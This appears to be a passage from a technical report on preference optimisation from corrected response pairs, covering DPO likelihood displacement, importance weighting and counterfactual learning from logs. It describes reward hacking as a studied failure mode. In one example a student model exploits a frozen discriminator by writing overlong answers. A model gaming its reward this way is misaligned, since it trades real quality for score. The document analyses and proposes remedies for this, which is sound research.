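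A model represents the text so far as a vector h and each possible next token as a vector W, and it scores a token by taking the inner product of the two. DPO on a one-token pair moves h in the direction W(preferred) − W(rejected). In a two-dimensional example, where the dimensions are agreement and emphasis, "No" is at (−1, 0), "Never" is at (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" is at (1, 0). If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the update direction is (0.2, −1). Adding this vector to h lowers the score of "Never" by 1.24 and that of "No" by 0.2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2. The update raises "No" relative to "Never", as the label requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

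For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors along the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score predicts more displacement. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the order of the scores matched the order of displacement exactly. The score also depends on length. If every internal vector were the same unit vector, the score would be n⁺(n⁻ − n⁺), where n⁺ is the length of the preferred response and n⁻ the length of the rejected one, so it would be positive whenever the rejected response was longer. On this measure, corrections that shorten a long answer are riskier than corrections that add to it.

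Light edits also look risky because they leave most of the text unchanged. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites Pal and colleagues' observation that DPO can lose accuracy when the edit distance between the two responses is small. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement in their experiments. But models wrote UltraFeedback's answers independently, so even its closest pairs may differ more than a draft and a light edit do.

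Training can also backfire when a judge ranks pairs of the model's own answers. When Razin and colleagues used pairs of this kind to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in favour of another, and some of the probability went to compliant answers. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall, as did training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models. In *More is Less*, by contrast, pairs of the model's own answers produced the safest models. Taking both responses from the same model removes authorship as a spurious cue, but it does not ensure that they differ in the way the developer wants to teach.

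### Pushing down unlikely text

The rejected response's own probability also affects where the lost probability goes. Consider four possible next tokens, A to D. A training step that pushes one of them down lowers its score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. Here are the results of one large step, without any upward push on a preferred token:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
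|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, moves probability from B and C to A. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) calls this the *squeezing effect*, in which every response loses probability except the one the model is most confident about.

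Training on fresh logs is like pushing down A, because the model was likely to write the rejected text. Lowering that text's probability raises the probability of its alternatives. But if the correction uses D, D gains only 0.2 percentage points, while B gains 8 even though it may appear in neither response. An unlikely correction gains little from lowering the probability of the logged text, and depends almost entirely on training that raises its own.

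Training on stale logs corresponds to pushing down D. If an updated model no longer makes the logged mistake, pushing down that response mostly strengthens whatever response is already most likely. Within one DPO run, the weight on a pair shrinks as the logged response becomes less likely. But starting a new round with the updated model as the reference resets the weight to one half, even for mistakes that the model no longer makes. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, likewise traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already unlikely under the model.

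Ren and Sutherland's analysis of the squeezing effect suggests making the rejected text more likely before DPO begins. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes their procedure, "extend", which first uses supervised training to teach the model both responses in each pair. Other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO. With stale corrected pairs, the procedure teaches the model its old mistakes again before DPO trains them away.

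### Remedies that change the loss

The oldest remedy is to add supervised training on the preferred response. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out that this added term can weigh heavily. In the worked example, with β = 0.1 and a supervised term of weight 1, the supervised push on the correction starts out 20 times as strong as DPO's. Once the margin between the two responses has grown by 40 nats, it is more than 500 times as strong, and training has become imitation of the corrector. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive instead subtracts a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, without raising the preferred response's probability.

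Bounded-DPO limits how much a model can lower the loss by suppressing the rejected (logged) response. It replaces π(y⁻) in the loss with the mixture λπ(y⁻) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻). For a single pair, the preferred response provably keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability as long as the loss never rises. With λ = 0.5, lowering the logged response's probability can contribute at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the gap. In the worked example, the other 39.3 of the 40 nats must come from raising the correction's probability, so this method too relies mainly on imitation.

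Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the penalty for leaving the reference model. The DPO loss is the same whether that penalty covers every possible response or only the two in the pair. If it covers only the pair and some unseen response has at least as high a reward, the optimum gives each response in the pair at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio of a response's current probability to its reference probability, so β grows tenfold if the response falls to a tenth of its reference probability.

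With β = 0.1, SquaredPO reaches a preference of 0.98 in the worked example once the logged response's log-probability has fallen by about 2.7 nats, even if the correction's has not changed. This protects the correction from displacement but does little to teach it to the model. In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, SquaredPO was competitive with DPO.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) penalize changes in the combined probability of the two responses, after adjusting for length, so that probability taken from the logged response has to go to the correction. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% in relative terms and general benchmark scores by more than 9%. They also found that a few tokens caused most of the displacement. Under DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the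 token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10.

Changing the optimizer is another option. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that pushes against rejected responses grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. It addresses this with an existing training method that avoids sharp regions.

Removing the push against rejected text altogether would do some harm. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's push toward chosen text from its push against rejected text, and finds that the latter works against the training goal early on but later helps on data unlike the training set. Yan and colleagues gave the rejected side its own, smaller β and found that poem writing improved as they lowered that value to about 0.08, then got worse below it. On mathematics,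 the same adjustment raised the share of full marks only from 29.9% to 30.1%.

### Two kinds of reward hacking from poor coverage

All of these problems can occur with correct labels. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study what happens when chance makes some labels wrong and the data contains few examples of certain responses. They distinguish two outcomes:

- In Type I reward hacking, a poor response that rarely appears in the data wins a comparison by luck, and training makes it too likely.
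- In Type II reward hacking, a good response that rarely appears loses by luck, and training damages a model that already favoured it.

They prove that DPO and several of its variants are vulnerable to both types of failure, using examples with three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I example, the data covers the best response well, but the trained policy still falls more than 0.15 short of the best available average reward with a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%. That figure can be read as 37% times 27%. A response expected to appear once in the data appears exactly once with a probability of at least about 37%, and a response whose reward is one unit lower wins a comparison 27% of the time. In the Type II example, the model is already the best available before training, and training lowers its average reward by more than 0.1 with at least the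 same probability.

Staying close to the reference model does not prevent either outcome. The penalty in DPO depends on how far the model moves, not on how many comparisons support the move. If a response appears in one comparison and wins it, the data contains no evidence against it, and the loss keeps falling as its advantage over the losing response grows.

Corrected pairs replace these chance errors with systematic ones. If a clumsy phrase appears in only one correction and nowhere else, it is preferred every time it appears. If a good way of answering appears only among the logged responses, it is rejected every time, as the greeting was when terse users did all the editing. More comparisons would eventually average out the chance errors in judged pairs, but in corrected pairs they make a one-sided pattern look more reliable.

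Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy, POWER-DL, addresses the two problems separately. It optimizes against a pessimistic estimate of the reward, which limits the influence of poorly covered responses, and it gradually adjusts the labels so that untrustworthy pairs stop affecting the model. It beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2. But its guarantees assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, so they don't cover labels based on authorship.

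### Training a reward model on the difference

Fitting a separate reward model avoids displacement at that stage, because it changes only the scores and not the language model's probabilities. Yan and colleagues show that the gradients on the preferred and rejected scores are always equal and opposite. In their tests, a reward model's accuracy was steadier during training than DPO's. The danger comes later, when reinforcement learning raises the reward model's scores on text that came from neither the logged outputs nor the corrections.

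Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested this by training a *student* model to write like a stronger *teacher*, GPT-5-Chat. Their reward model was a discriminator trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's answer above the student's. Its training data had the same form as corrected pairs, except that the teacher never saw the student's answers.

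In one version, they gave the student supervised training on the teacher's answers, trained the discriminator on that student's outputs, and then froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning against this fixed reward, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. In the other version, they kept updating the discriminator on the student's latest outputs, and training remained stable for thousands of steps.

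The earlier length example suggests why. When corrections are slightly longer than logged answers, the fitted reward keeps rising with length. A student trained on that reward learns to write answers longer than the usual correction, and the discriminator was trained on few examples that long. A frozen discriminator keeps rewarding extra words, but an updated one is also trained on these overlong answers as rejected examples, so it penalizes extra length once they are longer than the teacher's.

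With discriminator updates, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 52.1 on held-out chat prompts, compared with 50.6 after supervised training alone and 51.7 for the teacher. GPT-4o did the scoring, so a preference for the style of a model from the same company may have helped. Human annotators also usually preferred the new method's answers. The scores come from versions of each model that the researchers selected partly for acceptable answer length. The student was still trained to write like the teacher. Updating the discriminator prevents the student from exaggerating the teacher's habits, but does not separate those habits from quality.

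Updating the discriminator on only the latest outputs also has a weakness. If the student temporarily stops making a mistake, the discriminator no longer sees examples of it and may stop penalizing it. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with earlier comparisons. The student still learned only from its new outputs.

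The best-fitting score is again the author ratio, here the log of the teacher's probability of giving an answer divided by that answer's probability in a mixture of old and new student outputs. In one example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the current student does the reverse. Using only the current student's outputs, the score gap between A and B is log 16, or 2.77. If earlier students gave each answer half the time, mixing in an equal number of their outputs reduces the gap to 2.01. The discriminator still favours A, but its scores depend less on the student's latest shift.

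Across two students and three judge models, this raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over the original method. In one run, the discriminator did worse than chance on new outputs once instead of six times. Ma and colleagues also derive that old comparisons help only if they reduce the random error in the reward by more than the squared bias they introduce. Their pool held only about 16 steps' worth of comparisons, so the stored data was recent, and they did not test logs from a model version several months old.

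A reward model trained once on stored corrected pairs resembles the frozen discriminator. A stale log makes the problem worse because the current model's outputs already differ from those the reward model was trained on. Old pairs can still be useful as examples of past mistakes if they are combined with new outputs. The new outputs don't require new corrections. In both studies, the teacher's answers stayed the same, and the researchers paired them with new student answers to the same prompts. A developer could reuse stored corrections in this way, but some of the new answers may be better than the old correction, and the pairs would still label them as worse.

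## Importance weighting and its conditions

An old log contains too many of the responses that an earlier model favoured and too few of those the current model would write. Importance weighting, the standard statistical correction, counts each logged item more or less heavily depending on how likely the current model is to produce it. This can correct for a difference in which responses appear, but it doesn't fix errors in the labels, which are the main fault in corrected pairs.

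### Estimating how another policy would have done

Counterfactual learning from logs began with systems such as search engines and ad placement. The system receives a *context* x, such as a query, takes an *action* y, such as showing an ad, and gets a score s(x, y), such as a click. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is the whole response. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) calls the log biased, because it over-represents the actions the logging policy favoured, and incomplete, because it doesn't show how other actions would have scored. A company can avoid both problems by testing a new policy on live users, but it has to repeat the test for every policy it wants to compare.

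The alternative is to store each action's propensity, the probability with which the logging policy chose it. Suppose a delivery service's model opens 80% of its replies about late orders with an apology and 20% with the order's status. Customers rate 50% of the first kind and 70% of the second kind as helpful, so the log's average is 54%. An estimate for a policy with the opposite proportions counts each logged apology 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times and each status reply 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. In 1,000 replies, customers rated 400 apologies and 140 status replies as helpful, so the estimate is (400 × 0.25 + 140 × 4)/1,000 = 66%, which is exactly what the new policy would average.

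For any new policy π and logging policy μ, the *inverse propensity estimator* is

V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σ w_i · s_i, where w_i = π(y_i | x_i) / μ(y_i | x_i)

The ratio w is the importance weight. For a single prompt, the expected value of one term is

Σ_y μ(y | x) · [ π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ] · s(x, y) = Σ_y π(y | x) · s(x, y)

Importance weighting multiplies each logged score by π/μ, the response's probability under the new policy π divided by its probability under the logging policy μ. In expectation, μ cancels and leaves the new policy's average score, so the estimator is unbiased. This requires overlap, meaning that μ is positive wherever π is. It also requires correct propensities and a score that depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who wrote the response.

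### Long responses and extreme weights

A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, point out that small differences at each token can compound into highly variable weights. If the log-ratio averages 0.1 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 10% more likely, a 200-token response has a weight of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The estimator is still unbiased, but the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the log contains such a response.

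The *effective sample size* measures how much data is left after weighting. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, defines it as

n_e = ( Σ w_i )² / Σ w_i²

With equal weights, the effective sample size n_e equals n. If one of 1,000 examples has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, n_e is 1,999²/1,000,999, or about 4. Owen describes a case in which 10,000 simulations of a software project had an effective size of 4.9, with 43% of the weight on a single run. He solved the problem by drawing new samples from a better distribution, which a developer with a stored log cannot do.

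The effective sample size n_e can also be high when the estimate is poor. If the log contains none of the responses that would receive enormous weights, the remaining weights may be similar, which makes n_e high. Owen cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed grows roughly as the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the logging policy. If the log-ratio averages 20 over the new policy's responses, that divergence is 20 and the log needs about 485 million entries. A much smaller log will very probably give a poor estimate.

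The usual remedy is *clipping*, which replaces any weight above a limit M with M. With M = 10, the response with a weight of 485 million counts ten times. Clipping prevents one response from dominating, but it undercounts the responses whose probability rises by the largest factor under the new policy. Developers of language models clip at the level of tokens or whole responses, or drop items whose ratios are too extreme. All of these methods reduce variance but add some bias.

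Zhang and Zhang avoid these weights by comparing the scores of several responses to the same prompt. When they trained on a fixed set of logged answers to mathematics problems, their method overtook two rival methods after 160 updates and stayed ahead. But one of its guarantees depends on the largest ratio between the new policy's probability of a response and the logging policy's, so the method still needs the two policies to overlap.

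### Choosing a policy from noisy estimates

Learning is harder than evaluation because it searches through many policies for the one with the best estimate. Such a search favours lucky overestimates, and these are most common among policies with extreme weights. Swaminathan and Joachims's answer, *counterfactual risk minimization*, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In terms of scores, it maximizes

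V̂_M(π) − λ · √( Var(π) / n )

where V̂_M uses weights clipped at M, Var(π) is the variance of the weighted scores in the log, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one policy has an estimate of 0.75 with a standard error of 0.10, and another has 0.70 with a standard error of 0.02. With λ = 1, the second wins by 0.68 to 0.65. The rule comes from a bound that holds, with high probability, for every policy in the search at once. It steers training toward policies that the log can evaluate.

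The estimator has another weakness, which Swaminathan and Joachims call *propensity overfitting* in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. For example, a logging policy might answer 100 questions once each, choosing at random from 100 possible answers to each question. A right answer scores 2 and a wrong one scores 1. A policy that repeats every logged answer gives each one a weight of 100, so its estimated score is at least 100, although no policy's true score can exceed 2. Subtracting 2 from every score should not change how policies compare, but a policy that avoids every logged answer then has an estimated score of 0, the same as a perfect policy.

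The average weight exposes both failures. It should be close to 1 when overlap holds, but it is 100 for the first policy and 0 for the second. *Self-normalization* builds this check into the estimate by dividing by the total weight:

V̂_SN(π) = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

The result is a weighted average of the scores users gave, so it stays within their range, and adding a constant to every score shifts it by exactly that constant. But the estimate has a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

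In one of Swaminathan and Joachims's tests, a policy had to decide which of 22 labels applied to each item. The logging policy got an average of 3.4 labels wrong. Training with ordinary weights and a variance penalty lowered this to 2.2 when all the losses were negative, but raised it to 17.3 when the researchers shifted the losses to be positive. Random guessing would get 11 wrong. Self-normalized training with the penalty got 2.1 wrong in both cases. Without the penalty it got 3.6 wrong, so the penalty was still necessary on this dataset.

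Subtracting a baseline β from the scores has a similar effect. The estimate becomes β plus the average of w·(s − β). Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that with enough data, self-normalization behaves like a baseline equal to the new policy's true average score. The best baseline, Cov(w, ws)/Var(w), usually differs from that average and never does worse in large samples. In the delivery example, the best baseline is 0.71 and the true average is 0.66. With 1,000 replies, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points for the plain estimator and 2.6 for either self-normalization or the best baseline. The best baseline gains almost nothing over self-normalization here, though Jeunen and Gupta expect a larger gain when the two policies differ greatly.

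*Doubly robust* estimation adds a model that predicts scores. It starts with the predicted score ŝ of the new policy's responses and uses the log only to correct the prediction's errors:

V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) · Σ_i [ Σ_y π(y | x_i) ŝ(x_i, y) + w_i · ( s_i − ŝ(x_i, y_i) ) ]

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) show that the bias of a doubly robust estimate, which combines predicted scores with weighting, depends on the product of the errors in the predicted scores and the propensities. The bias is therefore zero if either error is zero. Suppose the predictions are 0.10 too high and wrong propensities make the weights 20% too small. If the true average is 0.66, the predictions alone are off by 0.10, weighting alone is off by 0.13, and the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.02.

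In tests on nine classification datasets, the doubly robust estimator and inverse propensity weighting were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator had less variance. Those tests had known propensities and at most 26 actions. For text, a developer would have to replace the sum over all responses with a sample from the new policy, which is feasible. Scores for training the prediction model are harder to get. Corrected pairs contain no scores, and a reward model fitted to them predicts whether the model or the corrector wrote a response.

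### When the logging policy always gives the same answer

Many deployed systems use greedy decoding, so each prompt has only one possible response. That response has a propensity of 1 and every alternative has a propensity of 0, so the log contains no evidence about the alternatives. Swaminathan and Joachims note that it is easy to construct cases in which learning from such a log fails no matter how much data there is.

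Companies that offer machine translation have this problem, because showing users a less likely translation just to collect data is risky. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, therefore studied what happens when training simply ignores the missing alternatives. Their *deterministic propensity matching* sets every logged propensity to 1 and maximizes

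(1/n) · Σ s_i · π(y_i | x_i)

*Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that maximizing the score-weighted probability of logged outputs has a useless solution when all scores are positive. Giving every logged output a probability of 1 reaches the maximum, so the system learns to repeat its bad translations along with its good ones. Self-normalization prevents this because raising a bad translation's probability now lowers the average. But it allows another useless solution, in which one translation with the top score keeps some probability and all lower-scoring translations drop to zero, even those that were nearly as good. Nothing controls where the lost probability goes, much as in likelihood displacement under DPO.

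The fix uses the score predictor from doubly robust estimation. The predictor covers translations that are not in the log, so training can move probability toward those with high predicted scores. Lawrence and colleagues also multiply the prediction by a number chosen to minimize variance.

They tested these methods by adapting a German-to-English system to transcripts of TED talks. The score for each logged translation was its sentence-level BLEU, a measure of how closely it matches a reference translation. On the test set, the original system had a BLEU of 22.76, and a system tuned directly on reference translations reached 25.58. The gains from the logs were:

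| Method | Greedy log | Sampled log |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized | +0.67 | +0.58 |
| With predicted scores | +1.41 | +2.04 |
| With predicted scores and the multiplier | +2.02 | +2.09 |

The best method did almost as well with the greedy log as with one that met the overlap condition. Lawrence and colleagues attribute this to variation among the inputs. The same word or phrase appears in many sentences and is translated differently depending on context, so the log includes alternative translations even with only one translation per sentence. Their system had only about a dozen adjustable weights, so it had to generalize from one sentence to another. A large neural network can change its answer to one prompt with much less effect on the others, so it may benefit less from this variation.

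Self-normalization was also hard to use with neural networks, because it needs the current model's probability for every logged output, and recomputing these at each training step takes too much computation. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, reused a normalizing total computed from a slightly older version of the model. Their parser turned questions about places into database queries. Nine people checked its output for about 1,000 questions by answering yes or no to simple statements, such as whether the query named the right town. Each answer was used to score particular tokens in the query.

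Training on the human feedback raised the parser's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 57.45 to 58.44. Supervised training on only the entirely correct queries reached 57.79. With a simulated log of 22,765 questions, training on feedback scored 64.41 and supervised training scored 63.22. There, plain propensity matching scored 61.80. Adding normalization alone raised it to 62.91, while adding scores for individual tokens raised it to 63.85, so more detailed feedback helped more than better weighting.

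### Responses that the log cannot cover

Random sampling does not guarantee overlap either. Many decoders discard unlikely tokens before sampling, so any response that contains one has a propensity of zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the estimator in effect gives such responses a score of 0, which can be too harsh or too generous depending on the scale. Suppose scores run from −1 to 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its probability on unsupported actions that each score −1, its estimate is also −0.1, no matter how much data is logged.

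They compare three remedies. One forbids every action that the logging policy could not have taken. With a greedy log, this would leave only the old model's answer. It also requires evaluating the old policy whenever the new one runs and, after several rounds of training, all the earlier policies too. It performed poorly in their experiments, probably because it often ruled out the best action.

Another remedy is to fill in the missing scores with either the lowest possible score or a regression model's prediction. Predictions usually worked better, and the doubly robust estimator, which uses them automatically, was among the best methods. But accuracy fell substantially when the researchers hid some input features from the regression model.

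The remedy they recommend is to limit how much probability the new policy may put on unsupported actions. The log can measure this amount, because on average

(average weight) + (probability on unsupported actions) = 1

On CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of unsupported actions rose from 43% to 81%. The experiment used no regression model, so errors in such a model could not have affected the result.

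For text, the same measurement is much less reliable. The experiments set every propensity below 1% to zero, and the guarantee requires a log whose size grows as 1/p², where p is the smallest propensity above zero. A whole response with a log-probability of −60, like the logged one in the DPO example, makes 1/p² about 10⁵². In a log of ordinary size, a low average weight may mean that the new policy favours unsupported responses, or that the log is too small to contain the rare responses with huge weights.

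### Propensities for corrected pairs

A developer can compute the propensity of a logged response from the sum of its token log-probabilities under the logging policy, including the effect of temperature and discarded tokens. Storing the propensity when the model generates the response is safer because, as Zhang and Zhang note, training software and serving software can assign different probabilities even when they run the same model.

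A correction written by a person has no known probability. The developer could fit a language model to the corrections and use its probabilities as estimates of the reviewer's, but small errors on each token would multiply into a large error in the weight. When a stronger model writes the corrections, its probabilities may be available, provided that the developer computes them using the same input the model had, namely the prompt and any draft it saw.

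The decision to edit also has a propensity, which is the probability that a user edits a given answer. Suppose users edit 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Weighting the resulting pairs by the inverse of these rates, 2.5 for wrong answers and 10 for right ones, makes their logged outputs resemble everything the model wrote. In the marker example, where a closing offer of further help distinguishes the authors, this lowers the factor for a right answer from 24 back to 6. The weights remove the bias, but they also remove the useful information about quality in users' choice of what to edit.

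To estimate these propensities, the developer must keep records of the answers users accepted. Weighting cannot recover kinds of answers that users never edit. A simpler design is to have reviewers rewrite a random 5% of outputs, which gives every output the same propensity and makes the weights unnecessary.

### Why weights cannot separate style from quality

Even perfect propensities would leave the central problem of corrected pairs in place. The argument rests on three premises:

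1. Importance weighting needs a score that belongs to the response. In Swaminathan and Joachims's formulation, the score is a function of the prompt and the response, so a sentence earns the same score whichever policy wrote it.
2. Corrected pairs have only a label based on authorship. No pair records a case in which the logged response was the better one.
3. A weight changes how much a pair counts. It does not change which response won.

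Let ω(a, b) be the weight on a pair in which a is the correction and b is the logged response. If the two authors write independently, the odds that a is preferred to b in the weighted data are

[ h(a | x) · μ(b | x) · ω(a, b) ] / [ h(b | x) · μ(a | x) · ω(b, a) ]

A weight that stays the same when responses a and b swap places cancels out, leaving the original author ratio. Importance weights can instead make the corrections match another distribution h′ and the logged responses match μ′. The best-fitting reward is then log(h′/μ′), up to a constant for each prompt, which is still an author ratio but for two different authors. To make this ratio measure quality, the developer would have to choose h′ and μ′ accordingly, which requires already knowing what makes a response good.

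In the marker example, 90% of corrections and 5% of logged responses contain the closing offer, while 90% of corrections and 60% of logged responses are right. Suppose the current model now makes the offer in half its answers and is still right 60% of the time. Weighting logged responses with the offer by 10 and those without it by 0.53 makes the log match the current model's rate of offers. This corrects the shift between the old model and the new one, and reduces the marker's factor in the reward from 171 to 9. But the factor for a right answer is only 6, so a wrong answer with the offer still has a 60% chance of being preferred to a right answer without it.

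A developer who knows that the offer is irrelevant can weight corrections with the offer by 0.056 and those without it by 9.5. This reduces the offer's frequency among corrections to 5%, the same as in the original log. The offer then has no effect on the reward, and a right answer keeps its factor of 6. However, the weighting reduces the effective sample size of 10,000 corrections to about 1,100.

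The same method could just as easily remove the reward for correctness. Weighting right corrections by 0.67 and wrong ones by 4 makes them right 60% of the time, like the logged responses, so only the closing offer is rewarded. The developer must choose the weights based on knowing that accuracy matters and the offer does not, because the pairs do not contain that information.

No weighting rule can find customers' preferences in the data alone. One group of customers might want right answers and ignore the offer, while another wants the offer and never notices mistakes. If reviewers write the same corrections for both groups, the two datasets are identical, including every propensity. Any rule that computes weights from the data will then train the same model for both groups, so it cannot follow both groups' preferences.

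Balancing known habits also reduces the effective sample size more as their number grows. With 20 independent habits, each found in 60% of corrections and 40% of logged responses, weighting 10,000 corrections to match the log would leave an effective sample size of about 460. If every correction contains the closing offer, overlap fails completely because there are no examples without it to weight up. Balancing known habits also leaves any unidentified ones in the reward.

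Some logs do contain a score that does not depend on who wrote the text, such as a customer's rating. The amount of editing a draft needed can also be used as a score, if the developer accepts less editing as a sign of a better draft. With either score, the estimators above can compare policies that stay close to the logging policy. But the correction then serves only to measure the draft. Developers cannot use the log to evaluate a fact that the reviewer added and the model had almost no chance of writing, although such additions are the main reason for collecting corrections.

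## Reweighting preference pairs toward the current model

A model changes as it trains, so old preference pairs may compare responses that it would no longer write. Several methods address this with importance weights, which give more influence to pairs that resemble the model's current output. In a corrected pair, the model would almost never have written the preferred response, so some of these methods reduce that pair's influence, occasionally to almost nothing. The weights cannot turn a label based on who wrote each response into one based on quality.

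### Weighting by the current model's probability

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, introduced Weighted Preference Optimization. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the current model's probability of writing both responses:

L = −E [ π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x) · log σ( implicit reward of y⁺ − implicit reward of y⁻ ) ]

The weights change as the model changes, but each gradient step treats them as constants, so the model cannot lower its loss simply by making a difficult pair less likely.

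The formula comes from a thought experiment in which we draw a prompt from the dataset, sample two responses from the current model, and keep them only if the dataset already contains that pair and its label. If we repeated this endlessly, each pair would appear in proportion to the product of the probabilities the current model assigns to its two responses.

For long responses, that product is tiny and varies enormously between pairs. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

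w(y) = exp( (1/|y|) · Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) )

where |y| is the number of tokens. They also adjust for confidence, because a model spreads its probability more widely on some prompts than on others. At each position they divide the token's probability by Σ_v π(v)², the average probability of a token sampled there. This brings the weights of the model's own samples closer to 1.

They trained two models on 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, and ran each experiment five times. Weighting the pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% under DPO to 24.4% for Mistral-7B, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without the confidence adjustment, Mistral reached 22.0%. Llama's score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, fell from 75.8 before training to 74.7 after DPO and 72.0 after the weighted version.

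In another experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote one response to each prompt and scored it alongside five from the model, and the researchers built preference pairs from the scores. The weighted loss again scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with 42.0% against 37.9% for Mistral and 45.8% against 44.2% for Llama, though Llama's gain was close to the variation between runs. Either source's response could win a comparison, so this experiment does not show what happens when one source always wins.

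### What the weight does to a correction

In the worked example from the section on training dynamics, the correction and the logged response are each 100 tokens long, and the model gives them log-probabilities of −150 and −60, respectively. Without length normalization, this pair's weight is e^(−210). A pair of the model's own samples, each with a log-probability of −60, would have a weight of e^(−120). The corrected pair would therefore count e^(−90) times as much and have almost no effect on training. With length normalization, the weights are 0.12 for the corrected pair and 0.30 for the pair of samples, so the corrected pair counts about 41% as much.

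If the dataset contains only corrected pairs, a shared reduction of this size acts much like a lower learning rate, so the differences between corrections matter more. Suppose a reviewer changes only one token, replacing the model's choice, which had a log-probability of −0.6, with one at −12. With length normalization, that correction loses only 11% of its weight, while a complete rewrite at −1.5 per token loses 59%.

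Reweighting protects the model when a rewrite mostly changes style. It favours small repairs in the model's own style, which is usually what a developer wants from the delivery example. But a correction that shows a new way to solve a mathematics problem may be unfamiliar to the model throughout, and reweighting reduces its weight as much as that of a reply that differs only in style. Without length normalization, even the one-token repair would count only about 1/90,000 as much as the unedited text.

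A weight on the whole pair also cannot separate the repair from the surrounding wording. *GAW-PO* (2026) weights individual tokens of the rejected response, since some may be unrelated to why it lost. In the delivery pair, such weights could concentrate the penalty on the false claim about the kitchen and leave the greeting alone. *PORT* (2026) also weights tokens, but does so to handle noisy labels. Labels based on authorship can be consistent and still reward the wrong thing, so a method designed for noise may not detect the problem.

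Zhou and colleagues tested the two parts of their weight separately. Using only the rejected response's probability gave roughly the full benefit, while using only the preferred response's probability did worse than the full method in every setting and worse than plain DPO in most. This is discouraging for fresh corrected pairs, because their logged responses are already typical of the model, so most of the variation in weight comes from the preferred response's probability.

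Reweighting is better suited to stale logs. If an updated model no longer makes an old mistake, the mistake's low probability reduces the pair's weight, so training does less to suppress text the model was already unlikely to write. A developer could base the weight on the rejected output alone, which would keep this benefit without down-weighting pairs whose corrections are unlikely under the current model.

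The full weight, π(y⁺)·π(y⁻), stays the same if the two responses are swapped, so with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, training would still lead to the author ratio. In practice, the weights affect which pairs a limited model fits first and most closely.

### Dividing by the original model's probability

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the current model's probability is only half of an importance weight. The other half is the probability under the policy that produced the data:

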